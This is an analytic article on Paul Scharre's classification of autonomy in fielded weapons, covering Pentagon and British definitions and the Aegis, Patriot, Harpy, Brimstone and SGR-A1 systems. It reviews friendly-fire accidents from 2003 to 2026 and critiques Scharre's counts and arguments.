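# Paul Scharre's survey of autonomy in weapons already in service

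## How Scharre sorts weapons by who chooses the target

Paul Scharre is an American defense analyst who studies how much militaries have automated the work of attacking targets. He served as an Army Ranger and then as a policy official at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. He now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

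Scharre surveys weapons already in service mainly in two works. In February 2015 he published a CNAS working paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper proposed a set of definitions, described how militaries had used autonomy since the Second World War, and appended a catalogue of sixteen systems. The third chapter of Scharre's 2018 book, *Army of None*, covers the same material for general readers and adds cases.

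### The engagement cycle

Scharre classifies whole weapon systems, not missiles or guns alone. In chapter 3 of *Army of None*, he describes a weapon system as a sensor that finds the enemy, a person or computer that decides whether to attack, and a munition. The steps of an attack, which he calls the engagement cycle, are searching for a target, detecting it, deciding to attack it and attacking it.

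Scharre and Horowitz count a long-range air-to-air missile shot as a human-controlled attack, even though machines do much of that cycle, because the pilot decides which aircraft or group of aircraft to hit. Radar and a computer find and identify a distant aircraft. The pilot has no view or image of it, only data such as its altitude, its speed and its reply to an electronic identification signal. After the pilot decides to fire, the missile may fly to a point in space, switch on its own seeker and steer onto whatever it finds there, with no way for the pilot to call it back.

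That one decision produces three classes:

- A semi-autonomous weapon (human in the loop) attacks only the specific target or group of targets a human has chosen. Germany's Wren torpedo of the Second World War steered itself toward propeller noise, but a U-boat crew had first found a ship and fired at it.
- A supervised autonomous weapon (human on the loop) chooses and attacks targets itself while a human watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots at missiles closing on a ship, is one.
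- A fully autonomous weapon (human out of the loop) chooses and attacks targets itself with no human able to intervene. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, in service from 1982 to 1994, could fly a search pattern over the sea and attack a Soviet ship if it found one. The Navy never fired it in combat.

The 2015 paper also suggested plainer names, "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" weapons, which would have avoided the word "autonomy". Scharre went back to "autonomous" in the book.

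### Freedom, not intelligence

Scharre thinks much of the confusion about the word "autonomy" comes from people using it for three different things. The first is the relation between machine and human, meaning whether the machine stops and waits for a person, runs under a person's supervision, or runs alone. The second is the machine's complexity, which ranges from a toaster through a programmable thermostat to software that learns. The third is the task the machine performs. A description of autonomy has to include the task because a land mine and a toaster are both simple devices that run unsupervised once set, yet only the mine worries people.

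The three vary independently. Engineers can give a missile a far better seeker without giving it any more control over what it attacks. Scharre writes in chapter 3 of the book, "It is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon." He uses "freedom" to mean how long a weapon can search, and over how large an area, before it attacks.

Scharre applies the idea to some weapons that are hard to classify. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American canister that an aircraft drops near enemy armor. It releases ten submunitions, which together release forty small discs. Each disc has laser and infrared sensors and can fire a metal slug down into a vehicle beneath it. Nobody assigns a particular tank to a particular disc, but each disc has only a few seconds to search and the forty together cover only several acres, so the weapon is useless unless the aircrew already knows that a group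 of tanks is there. Scharre admits that it "defies categorization" and finally likens it to forty homing missiles fired at one tight cluster. The American CAPTOR mine was moored to the seabed like other naval mines, but it released a torpedo with a published range of 8,000 yards. Scharre and Horowitz therefore place mines of this kind closer to munitions that roam in search of a target.

Ordinary mines fit less well. No human picks the victim, and a mine can wait for years, so its freedom in time is close to unlimited. Scharre and Horowitz still leave mines out of the discussion because they are simple and predictable and stay where someone put them. That is a reasonable judgment, but the wording of their definition does not obviously require it. Freedom to search is also a matter of degree, while the three classes are sharply separated. Scharre sets no number of minutes or square miles at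 which a weapon moves from one class to another. His clearest examples are very far apart, with a few seconds for the discs and more than two and a half hours for Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts for radars.

The classes also do not rank weapons by danger. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a fixed gun on a border poses a different risk from a mobile machine, that the open sea holds fewer civilians than a city, and that a malfunctioning bomber can do more harm than a malfunctioning machine gun.

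### The Pentagon's wording and Britain's

The 2015 definitions closely resemble the ones Scharre had helped to write into policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." In the 2015 paper, it is a system that "is intended to" select and engage targets that no human has specifically decided to attack. The later definition therefore depends on what the system's users intend rather than what the machine can do, and on what somebody decided beforehand rather than what the operator does after activation.

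The change was meant to answer critics who held that any missile with a seeker selects its own target. The directive handles the same objection with an explicit exception. A missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. Either way, a weapon's class depends partly on doctrine and training, so an inspector could not always determine it from the hardware alone.

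The two texts also differ on supervision, and this difference matters more. Under the directive, operators of a supervised weapon must have the means to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," whereas the paper requires only that they can monitor the system and halt it. Scharre and Horowitz concede that at the speeds involved, a crew may be able to prevent only the next wrong attack, not the first. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had gone further in a 2013 report that they excerpt, arguing that if a machine decides in nanoseconds, its human supervisor is in practice out of the loop. On that view, some weapons in Scharre's middle class belong in the last one.

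Scharre and Horowitz defend their definitions partly by noting that the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch, Heyns and the International Committee of the Red Cross all use similar ones. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Scharre helped write the Pentagon's definition, and under the Human Rights Watch version an in-the-loop robot can select the target itself as long as a human orders the use of force. Scharre and Horowitz also start from the premise that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today" and reject any definition that would include large numbers of existing weapons. Their finding that fully autonomous weapons are rare therefore follows partly from how they defined them. They have to treat supervised systems, which they count as autonomous and find in some thirty countries, as a "notable exception."

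Directive 3000.09 uses its classes to decide which weapons need extra review by senior officials. It does not ban any of them. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an Army colonel was "simply wrong" when he said in 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorize each engagement at some point.

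The Pentagon replaced the 2012 text in January 2023. Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, led the revision, and Inside Defense reported that he called it "not a major policy change." Breaking Defense found that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for program managers and a new working group but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wanted much more, agreed that the policy had not radically changed. The revision renamed "human-supervised" weapons "operator-supervised" but kept the basic test of whether a weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention.

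The Pentagon may soon make a larger change to the directive, or may already have made it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a hasty rewrite would pose to American troops and allies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* responded to the order by arguing that the software-driven chain from sensor to attack should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would extend Scharre's unit of analysis well beyond a ship or a missile battery. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon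 met it.

Britain long used "autonomous" in a different sense. Ministry of Defence doctrine on unmanned aircraft, issued in 2011 and again in 2017, reserved the term for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction," roughly as a person would, and classed anything less as "automated." No existing weapon came close to meeting that definition, so a British minister could promise never to build autonomous weapons without ruling out a missile that searches for its own targets. In *Army of None*, Scharre objects that this shifts the debate away from weapons that engineers could build soon and toward machines of the far future. A House of Lords committee criticized the definition in 2018 as out of step with those of other governments. By December 2023 a second Lords committee was complaining that the government had no working definition of autonomous weapons, so the old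 one seems to have lapsed without being replaced.

In March 2026, international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), much as Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015. In September, the UN's group of governmental experts adopted a report on three years of talks. EJIL: Talk!'s commentary on the report, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

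### The catalogue and the thirty nations

The survey's most cited figure is that at least thirty nations have supervised autonomous weapons. It comes from Appendix B of the 2015 paper, which lists "selected examples" of only these weapons. Six are air and missile defenses: Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx, SeaRAM, the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Kashtan. The other ten are active protection systems, which sit on an armored vehicle and shoot down a rocket or missile just before it hits. Each entry includes the date of introduction, manufacturer, country of manufacture and operators.

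Scharre and Horowitz compiled their list of sixteen systems from open sources: manufacturers' web pages, US Navy fact files, trade sites and news reports. They give no criteria for inclusion. The American Iron Curtain and Quick Kill and the South African LEDS-150 had not entered service when they wrote. Some details are questionable. For example, they date Patriot's entry into service to 2002, though American crews had fired it in the 1991 Gulf War.

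The wording of the headline count varies within the paper, where thirty nations "have" such systems, "use" them, "employ or have in development" at least one, and "operate" them. In chapter 3 of *Army of None* (2018), Scharre writes that at least thirty nations "currently employ" them, which keeps the number but drops the phrase about development.

By the appendix, a strict count of states with a fielded weapon is 28 or 29, close to the thirty named. Twenty-eight are listed as operators of at least one of the six air and missile defenses, all of which were in service. South Africa is included only because Saab built the LEDS-150 there, and Saab was still looking for a customer. France is included only for a vehicle system called Shark, which has an estimated introduction date of 2006, but one of the sources for it is a 2010 trade article about two companies "pursuing" the system.

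The list of thirty countries probably omits more operators than it wrongly includes. The Phalanx entry gives 25 navies as operators but names only 16. The appendix also repeats a rumor that Singapore had bought a German vehicle system, but Singapore is not among the thirty.

A larger survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, supports the same conclusion. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published it in 2017, using a dataset of 381 military systems, some of them unarmed. They also worked from open sources, but they recorded which functions each system could perform by itself, including movement, targeting and gathering intelligence, without first deciding which weapons were autonomous. They found automatic air defenses alone in at least 89 countries, about three times Scharre's figure. His "at least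 thirty" is therefore true, but much too low as an estimate of how far such weapons had spread by 2018.

Appendix B records who owns a system, which is weaker evidence of use than "employ" implies. Scharre notes in the book that several of these defenses have more than one mode, and in some modes a human must approve each shot. So a navy can own a supervised autonomous weapon for decades and rarely or never switch it to automatic.

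## How Aegis and Patriot fire without a further order

Air defenses have automatic modes mainly to counter saturation attacks, in which more missiles arrive at once than human operators can handle one by one. For chapter 10 of *Army of None*, Scharre visited the school in Dahlgren, Virginia, where the US Navy trains crews for Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. The school's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, told him that a ship's watch team has only ten or twelve people. They can deal with one or two threats by hand, but if cruise missiles come in from several directions while the team is also directing fighters and fighting off patrol boats, they can miss a missile. A second reason is that even a single ballistic missile may leave a crew too little time to work through an engagement.

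### The captain's rules on an Aegis ship

Aegis connects a ship's radar to its weapons. The Navy first fielded it in 1983, and more than eighty American warships carried it when Scharre wrote. A central computer, Command and Decision, follows rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each one sets how much of an attack the computer may carry out against a given kind of threat. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the statements to suit the region, the mission and the weapons the ship is likely to face, and the captain approves them. The crew can then switch them on in seconds, individually or in packages.

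Aegis has four settings for firing at a track, meaning an object the radar has detected:

- In manual, sailors carry out the engagement themselves.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution and a person decides whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before the missile leaves.
- In Auto-Special, the computer fires at any track that meets the criteria unless someone stops it.

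In Scharre's scheme, Aegis is a supervised autonomous weapon only in Auto-Special. A captain can combine settings, such as Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. Galluch kept Auto-Special for "kill or be killed" situations and said he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active.

Aegis also has a physical safeguard, the Fire Inhibit Switch. No voltage reaches the weapons until someone turns its key from red to green. When a ship arrives in a new area, the crew activates the ship's doctrine with the key on red to see whether any local traffic would have triggered it.

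Galluch's sailors demonstrated all four settings for Scharre in a simulator. In Manual, they went from identifying the threat to launching a missile in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. Scharre gives no time for Auto SM. In Auto-Special, nothing happened until an officer turned the key to green. Scharre then counted "only a handful of heartbeats" before the launch. The officer turned the key back to red as soon as the missile was away. In a final run, they let the computer fire and then pressed a button to abort. The simulated missile vanished from the screen a few seconds later.

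Scharre concluded that these sailors respected the automation without trusting it. But in each run the crew faced a single target that they knew was coming, which is the situation Galluch thinks people can handle by hand. In a saturation attack the key would have to stay on green, and the abort button would help only if someone noticed a mistake while the missile was still in flight. The demonstration shows how much control the equipment allows, but it is harder to say how much a crew would exercise in the kind of fight Auto-Special is for.

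### Two Patriot shootings in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defense against aircraft and missiles. In manual mode, an operator must approve each engagement. In auto-fire mode, the system attacks any threat that meets its criteria unless an operator halts it, so in this mode it is a supervised autonomous weapon. A battery can use different modes for different threats, and in either mode the operators can destroy a missile after launch. The launchers are separately set to "standby", which lets the battery track targets but not fire, or "operate", which lets it fire.

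In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard. Safeguard was an American system of the 1970s for fighting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, in more cluttered skies where objects are easier to misidentify, and the Army originally advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 anyway, because the steps of a ballistic missile engagement were too fast and complicated for people. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after the war. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning about automation in air defense, and after the 2003 accidents one of the Army's investigators told him that it had "predicted everything that happened."

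Chapter 9 of Scharre's book dates the first accident to the early hours of 23 March 2003. A British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which signals to radars that an aircraft is friendly, was not transmitting. The Patriot battery below could not have read the signal anyway, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's crew had older equipment than they had trained on, and it could not connect to the battalion's network.

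Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar emissions) heading for the battery's radar. The officer in charge, a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training, asked other units by radio whether they could see it. None could, though their radars may not have been positioned to detect it. With seconds left, the crew fired and killed both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Williams. The battery was in manual mode, and a human approved the shot.

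The Army then ordered batteries to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby, but it left auto-fire on for ballistic missiles. On 2 April, a Patriot unit on the road to Baghdad picked up a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The track probably came from interference between Patriot radars, which the Army had strung out along the highway instead of spreading them over an area as usual.

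According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher became active, it fired two missiles. Their seekers searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was transmitting a friendly signal, and Patriot's radar showed his jet as an aircraft. Both missiles hit the jet and killed him.

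This time an automatic mode was in use, and because of the new safeguard, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. Galluch's crew used much the same arrangement, with Auto-Special switched on and a red key keeping it from firing. Their use of it was safer because the people around the key knew which doctrine was active.

Army investigators blamed a culture of "trusting the system without question," and Scharre describes both shootings as cases of automation bias, or uncritical trust in what an automated system reports. That description fits the organization better than the lieutenant, because she did question the report and nobody had any information that contradicted it. Scharre is too generous when he writes that Patriot "did not fail, per se," because it tracked targets and shot them down when authorized. The system misidentified an airplane as a missile and later reported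 a missile in empty sky. Operational tests had already revealed the first error, but the Army had neither corrected it nor taught crews about it.

The sources also disagree about blame. Scharre says investigators found nobody at fault in either case. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the second shooting, for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

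In his book, Scharre overstates how often Patriot fired at the wrong target. He counts nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, all successful, and three fratricides, for an error rate of 25 percent. But in the third case, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery and knocked out its radar, without hurting the crew. Without that incident, Patriot fired at the wrong target in two of eleven engagements, or 18 percent, which is the figure Scharre gave two years earlier in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He reports in both texts that Army investigators called the rate "unacceptable," although the two rates differ. Eighteen percent is still a terrible rate, but with so few engagements, one more or one fewer accident would change it a lot.

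### Why Scharre trusted Aegis crews more

Scharre's explanation begins with who writes the rules. Patriot's designers had settled them years before the war, and operators could only choose among a handful of modes. Hawley calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none" affair, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. On an Aegis ship, the people who will use the rules write them for that deployment. Scharre says Aegis automation captures the captain's intent, while Patriot's captured the intent of its designers and testers.

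Aegis and Patriot also place authority at different levels of command. On an Aegis ship, only the captain, or a watch officer to whom the captain has delegated the power in written orders, may activate weapons doctrine. Galluch had eighteen years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships when he took command of the destroyer USS *Ramage*, while the lieutenant in Kuwait had almost no experience.

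Practice may matter most. Aegis crews use their system every day at sea and quickly learn how well they are doing, whereas Patriot crews, even on deployment, mostly watch screens on which little happens. Hawley told Scharre that the Army trained Patriot crews in a "sham environment." The Army judged commanders by how many crews they kept certified, so harder training could make a unit look worse. After 2003 the Army did teach crews to question Patriot's classifications, and the Air Force took over authority for its shots. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before, that the Army still moved operators on before they became proficient, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still turned up in tests.

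Aegis has had a worse accident than Patriot has. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The airliner was on its normal route, which led toward the ship, and was transmitting a civilian signal. The ship's crew became convinced that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. They radioed warnings and got no answer. The captain then gave the order to fire, so the computer did not fire by itself. All 290 people on the airliner died.

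Scharre treats the downing of Flight 655 as the reverse of the Patriot case. He blames human error and thinks automation might have helped, because a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired at an aircraft sending that signal on that route, and a computer would have kept track of both facts despite the confusion. This is plausible for Flight 655, whose signal was working, but automation would not protect an aircraft whose signal the ship could not read.

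### Normal accidents

Scharre explains such accidents with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads to other parts before people have time to understand it. The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The chain of failures took thirteen seconds, but the operators needed more than two hours to discover that one crucial valve had stuck open.

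Patriot seems to fit the theory that an accident will eventually happen. More than sixty batteries took part in the invasion of Iraq while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there were possibly millions of occasions for a battery to misread a friendly plane, and even a very rare fault was likely to show up. Scharre adds that the two shootings had different causes, which suggests that there were others yet to be found. The F/A-18 is the better example because the Tornado's loss was less of a surprise. The Army already knew about the misclassification problem and the poor performance of IFF, and Scharre concedes that a more vigilant organization could have prevented the Tornado's loss. The theory is also hard to refute, because a long safe period never counts against it.

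Under the rival theory, some organizations, which researchers call high-reliability organizations, keep very dangerous systems safe for decades. The usual examples include air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks. These organizations train people heavily, expect failure and study near misses. The US Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then began a strict inspection program called SUBSAFE, and an admiral told Congress in 2003 that no submarine certified under it had ever been lost. Scharre puts the Aegis community in this group, "at least during peacetime."

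Scharre doubts that the record would carry over to fully autonomous weapons. High reliability comes from long experience in the conditions where accidents happen, but militaries spend most of their time at peace. A test of Aegis doctrine with the key on red shows only how it responds to peacetime traffic. Enemies also look for weaknesses and exploit them, while nobody is trying to make an air traffic control system fail. Most important to him, the people who make these organizations reliable would be absent once a fully autonomous weapon was operating.

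The damage could also be greater. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* points out that a malfunctioning armed drone could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition, and that every copy might share the fault. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts make a more basic objection in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defense systems, arguing that automation has left operators with a supervisory role that is often nominal. To exercise real control, a person has to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening outside, and be able to question its output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a veto but very little of that understanding, awareness, or ability to question the system. Hawley, writing from inside the Army, reaches a similar view. He says officials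 would describe a system as under "positive human control" when that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console, and that an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system fully automated in practice.

Scharre accepts most of this for Patriot but rejects it for Aegis, where he thinks supervision is real. Whether he is right about Aegis depends a good deal on how its crews have performed since he wrote.

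### Later accidents

In 2018 Scharre could say that nothing like the *Vincennes* disaster had happened on an Aegis ship in nearly thirty years. From October 2023 Yemen's Houthi forces repeatedly attacked American warships in and around the Red Sea, and on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another F/A-18. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain had not ordered a cease-fire almost five minutes after the first report.

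The ship had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. Its IFF equipment and its data link to other units had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake.

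Published accounts of the investigation do not identify the Aegis setting in use, but they quote its finding that the captain's "decision to shoot was wrong." This suggests that the ship fired on a human order, not in Auto-Special. The Navy relieved the captain the following month. It found that the IFF fault affected other ships, and TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shooting.

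The accident weakens Scharre's contrast between Aegis culture and the Patriot culture of 2003, which are "180 degrees" apart in the book. *Gettysburg* had much the same problems as the battery that shot down the Tornado: unreliable identification, a poor connection to other units and too little time working with them. The accident also complicates what he says about *Vincennes*. A computer with permission to fire at cruise missiles might well have fired at this jet too, because the ship had already labeled it a cruise missile.

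His caveat about peacetime holds up better, and one accident doesn't represent the whole record. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) quotes the retired officer Bradley Martin, who says the ships had fought far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous fifty, and were "by and large handling those correctly." A former destroyer commander was less comfortable, saying that shipboard systems regularly go down, that the Navy rarely keeps one watch team together from training through deployment, and that there had been "a lot of luck involved." Without a count of engagements, nobody can calculate an error rate to compare with Patriot's two in eleven.

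Other recent cases provide less evidence about either system. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reported that a German warship in the Red Sea fired two missiles at an American drone and missed. German frigates do not carry Aegis, and it is unclear whether this one was in an automatic mode. The most serious allegation about Patriot concerns a Ukrainian F-16 that crashed in August 2024. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, said that a Patriot had shot it down, but the Ukrainian air force did not confirm this at the time. Even if she was right, it is not known whether the Patriot was in an automatic mode.

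Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later relayed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles. If so, Patriot was not involved, but US commanders had not publicly confirmed this. On 4 December 2026 the US military lost an F-16 in the Middle East to what it called "incorrect targeting." Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports that another American aircraft fired the shot, which rules out both Aegis and Patriot.

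## Whether Harpy, Brimstone and the SGR-A1 choose their own targets

Harpy, an Israeli weapon for destroying radars, is Scharre's main example of a fully autonomous weapon in service. Unlike Aegis and Patriot crews, the people who launch it cannot even try to stop an attack that a computer has begun. Scharre classifies the British missile Brimstone as semi-autonomous, but only just. He leaves the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, unclassified because he could not establish how it works.

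### Harpy and HARM

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a weapon that spends a long time flying over an area in search of a target and destroys itself in the attack. Its crew launches it toward an area where they believe there are enemy radars. Harpy flies a search pattern and, if it detects a radar signal that meets criteria set before launch, dives into the source. The crew chooses the type of radar to destroy and the area to search, but nobody chooses the particular radar that Harpy hits. Chapter 3 of *Army of None* lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers and says that China has reportedly copied the design.

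Radars are easy targets for a simple machine because they transmit. In the law review article *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Rebecca Crootof (2015) argues that armies can use Harpy lawfully, even though it cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because it detects, and so attacks, only radars. Her argument depends on how well Harpy's stored criteria exclude civilian radars, such as those at airports and on ships.

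Scharre compares Harpy with HARM, an American anti-radiation missile that aircraft fire at the same kind of target. Scharre and Horowitz work out how long each can stay in the air by dividing its maximum range by its top speed. For HARM, 90 kilometers at 1,200 kilometers per hour comes to four and a half minutes. For Harpy, 500 kilometers at 185 kilometers per hour comes to 2.7 hours, 36 times as long.

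These figures are rough. The ones for Harpy come from a 2013 study by Open Briefing, a research group, not from the manufacturer. The ones for HARM come from a US Navy fact sheet, and 1,200 kilometers per hour is only a lower limit on its speed. If HARM averaged twice that, it would be in the air for little more than two minutes. Harpy also has to reach its search area. If that were 200 kilometers away, the trip would take more than an hour and leave about 1.6 hours for searching, which is still far longer than HARM's entire flight.

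According to Scharre, HARM is useless unless the aircrew already knows of a radar to fire at, whereas a Harpy crew can launch without knowing of any particular one. The manufacturer promotes this use, describing Harpy as a "continuous, persistent lethal threat to enemy air defense systems" (quoted in Klare 2018, a review that shares the book's title, *Army of None*).

In a July 2014 post for Just Security, Scharre wrote that the two designs "may not be radically different," apart from Harpy's longer flight and probably wider field of view. He said the key difference was how people intend to use the weapon and what the operator has decided at launch.

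The later Harop, also called Harpy 2, has a communications link that lets an operator pick the target directly. Scharre describes this as a mode of operation, so a human may not always be in the loop.

### Brimstone and its kill box

Aircraft fire the Brimstone missile at ground vehicles or small boats from more than 20 kilometers away. Chapter 7 of Scharre's book describes three ways of guiding it. In Single Mode, a person points a laser at the target and the missile flies toward the reflection, so the person can keep steering it until it hits. In Dual Mode, a person also marks the target with a laser, but the missile switches to its own millimeter-wave radar in the final stage to follow a fast-moving target. A person picks the individual target in both modes, so both are clearly semi-autonomous.

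The remaining mode uses radar alone, and a software change is enough to enable it. The user sets a kill box, the area in which the missiles may attack, and can fire several at once. Each missile compares the radar returns in its path with a stored target signature and ignores those that do not match. The missiles divide the targets among themselves by order of firing, so that fewer hit the same vehicle.

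The manufacturer reports a trial of this mode against small boats in May 2013. One button press fired several Brimstones, which destroyed three boats inside a kill box, one of them moving, without damaging neutral vessels nearby. Scharre thinks the missile would work well against a swarm of attacking boats, but three boats, two of them apparently stationary, are a much easier target than a swarm. The manufacturer's wording doesn't make clear whether the neutral vessels were inside the kill box. If they were outside it, the boundary protected them, and the trial is no evidence that Brimstone can distinguish between boats. Scharre also cites a demonstration on land in which three missiles hit three vehicles without hitting neutral ones nearby.

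Scharre still calls Brimstone semi-autonomous in this mode because it cannot loiter. If the kill box is empty when the radar switches on, the missile is wasted, so the user has to know beforehand that targets are inside. He compares a salvo of Brimstones to the forty discs of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, since in both cases a human has decided to attack a known cluster of vehicles.

Scharre admits that little separates this missile from an autonomous weapon. With the same seeker and software, it would be one if it had an engine that let it circle over the kill box. A drone carrying the same seeker would also be an autonomous weapon. A commander could send either one to watch an area without knowing of any target there, and the drone could fly home if it found nothing.

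This reasoning shows that firing Brimstone blind would be wasteful, but it would still be possible. A pilot with an old report of tanks somewhere in a valley might decide that the chance of hitting one was worth a missile. Scharre does not say how vague the pilot's information can be before the missile, rather than the pilot, is choosing the target.

British officials have not been consistent either. Crootof quotes a 2007 Royal Air Force publication that called Brimstone "fully autonomous," but the government later said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. She could not tell whether the operator programs the missile to find one specific target or anything with certain characteristics, and said it would be autonomous in the second case. Scharre's description of the radar-only mode fits the second case, so Brimstone is probably autonomous by her test, though he says it stops short of that.

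### The SGR-A1 on the Korean border

People broadly agree on what Harpy and Brimstone do and argue over what to call them, but even the basic facts about the SGR-A1 are in dispute. Samsung Techwin developed this stationary armed robot for the South Korean government to guard the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reported that the robot used a low-light camera and pattern-recognition software to tell people from animals and objects, and could fire a built-in machine gun.

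Alexander Velez-Green writes in *The South Korean Sentry* (2015) that the SGR-A1 can spot people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. It can order an intruder to surrender and recognize dropped weapons and raised hands. Its gun reaches 800 meters. Velez-Green was then a research intern in the CNAS program that Scharre directed.

According to Scharre, the 2007 article said the robot had a fully automatic option for firing. It quoted Myung Ho Yoo, a Samsung engineer, as saying that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human." Scharre and Velez-Green both read "should" to mean the robot could also shoot without a human deciding. News outlets and academic reports later cited the SGR-A1 as a real autonomous weapon. In 2010 a Samsung spokesman denied this, saying the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures."

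Samsung may never have changed its account, although Scharre writes that it "backpedaled" in the face of bad publicity. Velez-Green cites a *Popular Science* article, also from 2007, in which Samsung already insisted that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, so the denial is about as old as the original report.

Velez-Green calls the reports of an automatic mode reliable. His sources include a university study for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news organizations, but it is unclear how many of them knew anything beyond the 2007 article. Later in the essay he concedes that "we cannot be sure," and adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to such a mode if it existed. This is a good reason to discount their denials, but it is not evidence that the mode exists.

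The best evidence against an automatic mode on the SGR-A1 comes from Human Rights Watch (2012), which had no reason to play one down because it was campaigning for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The group called the robot a "precursor" to such weapons that could fire "if a human grants the command." Samsung's sales literature, quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest*, describes a "remote controlled system." Neither source rules out an automatic mode, but both suggest that a human normally gives the order to fire.

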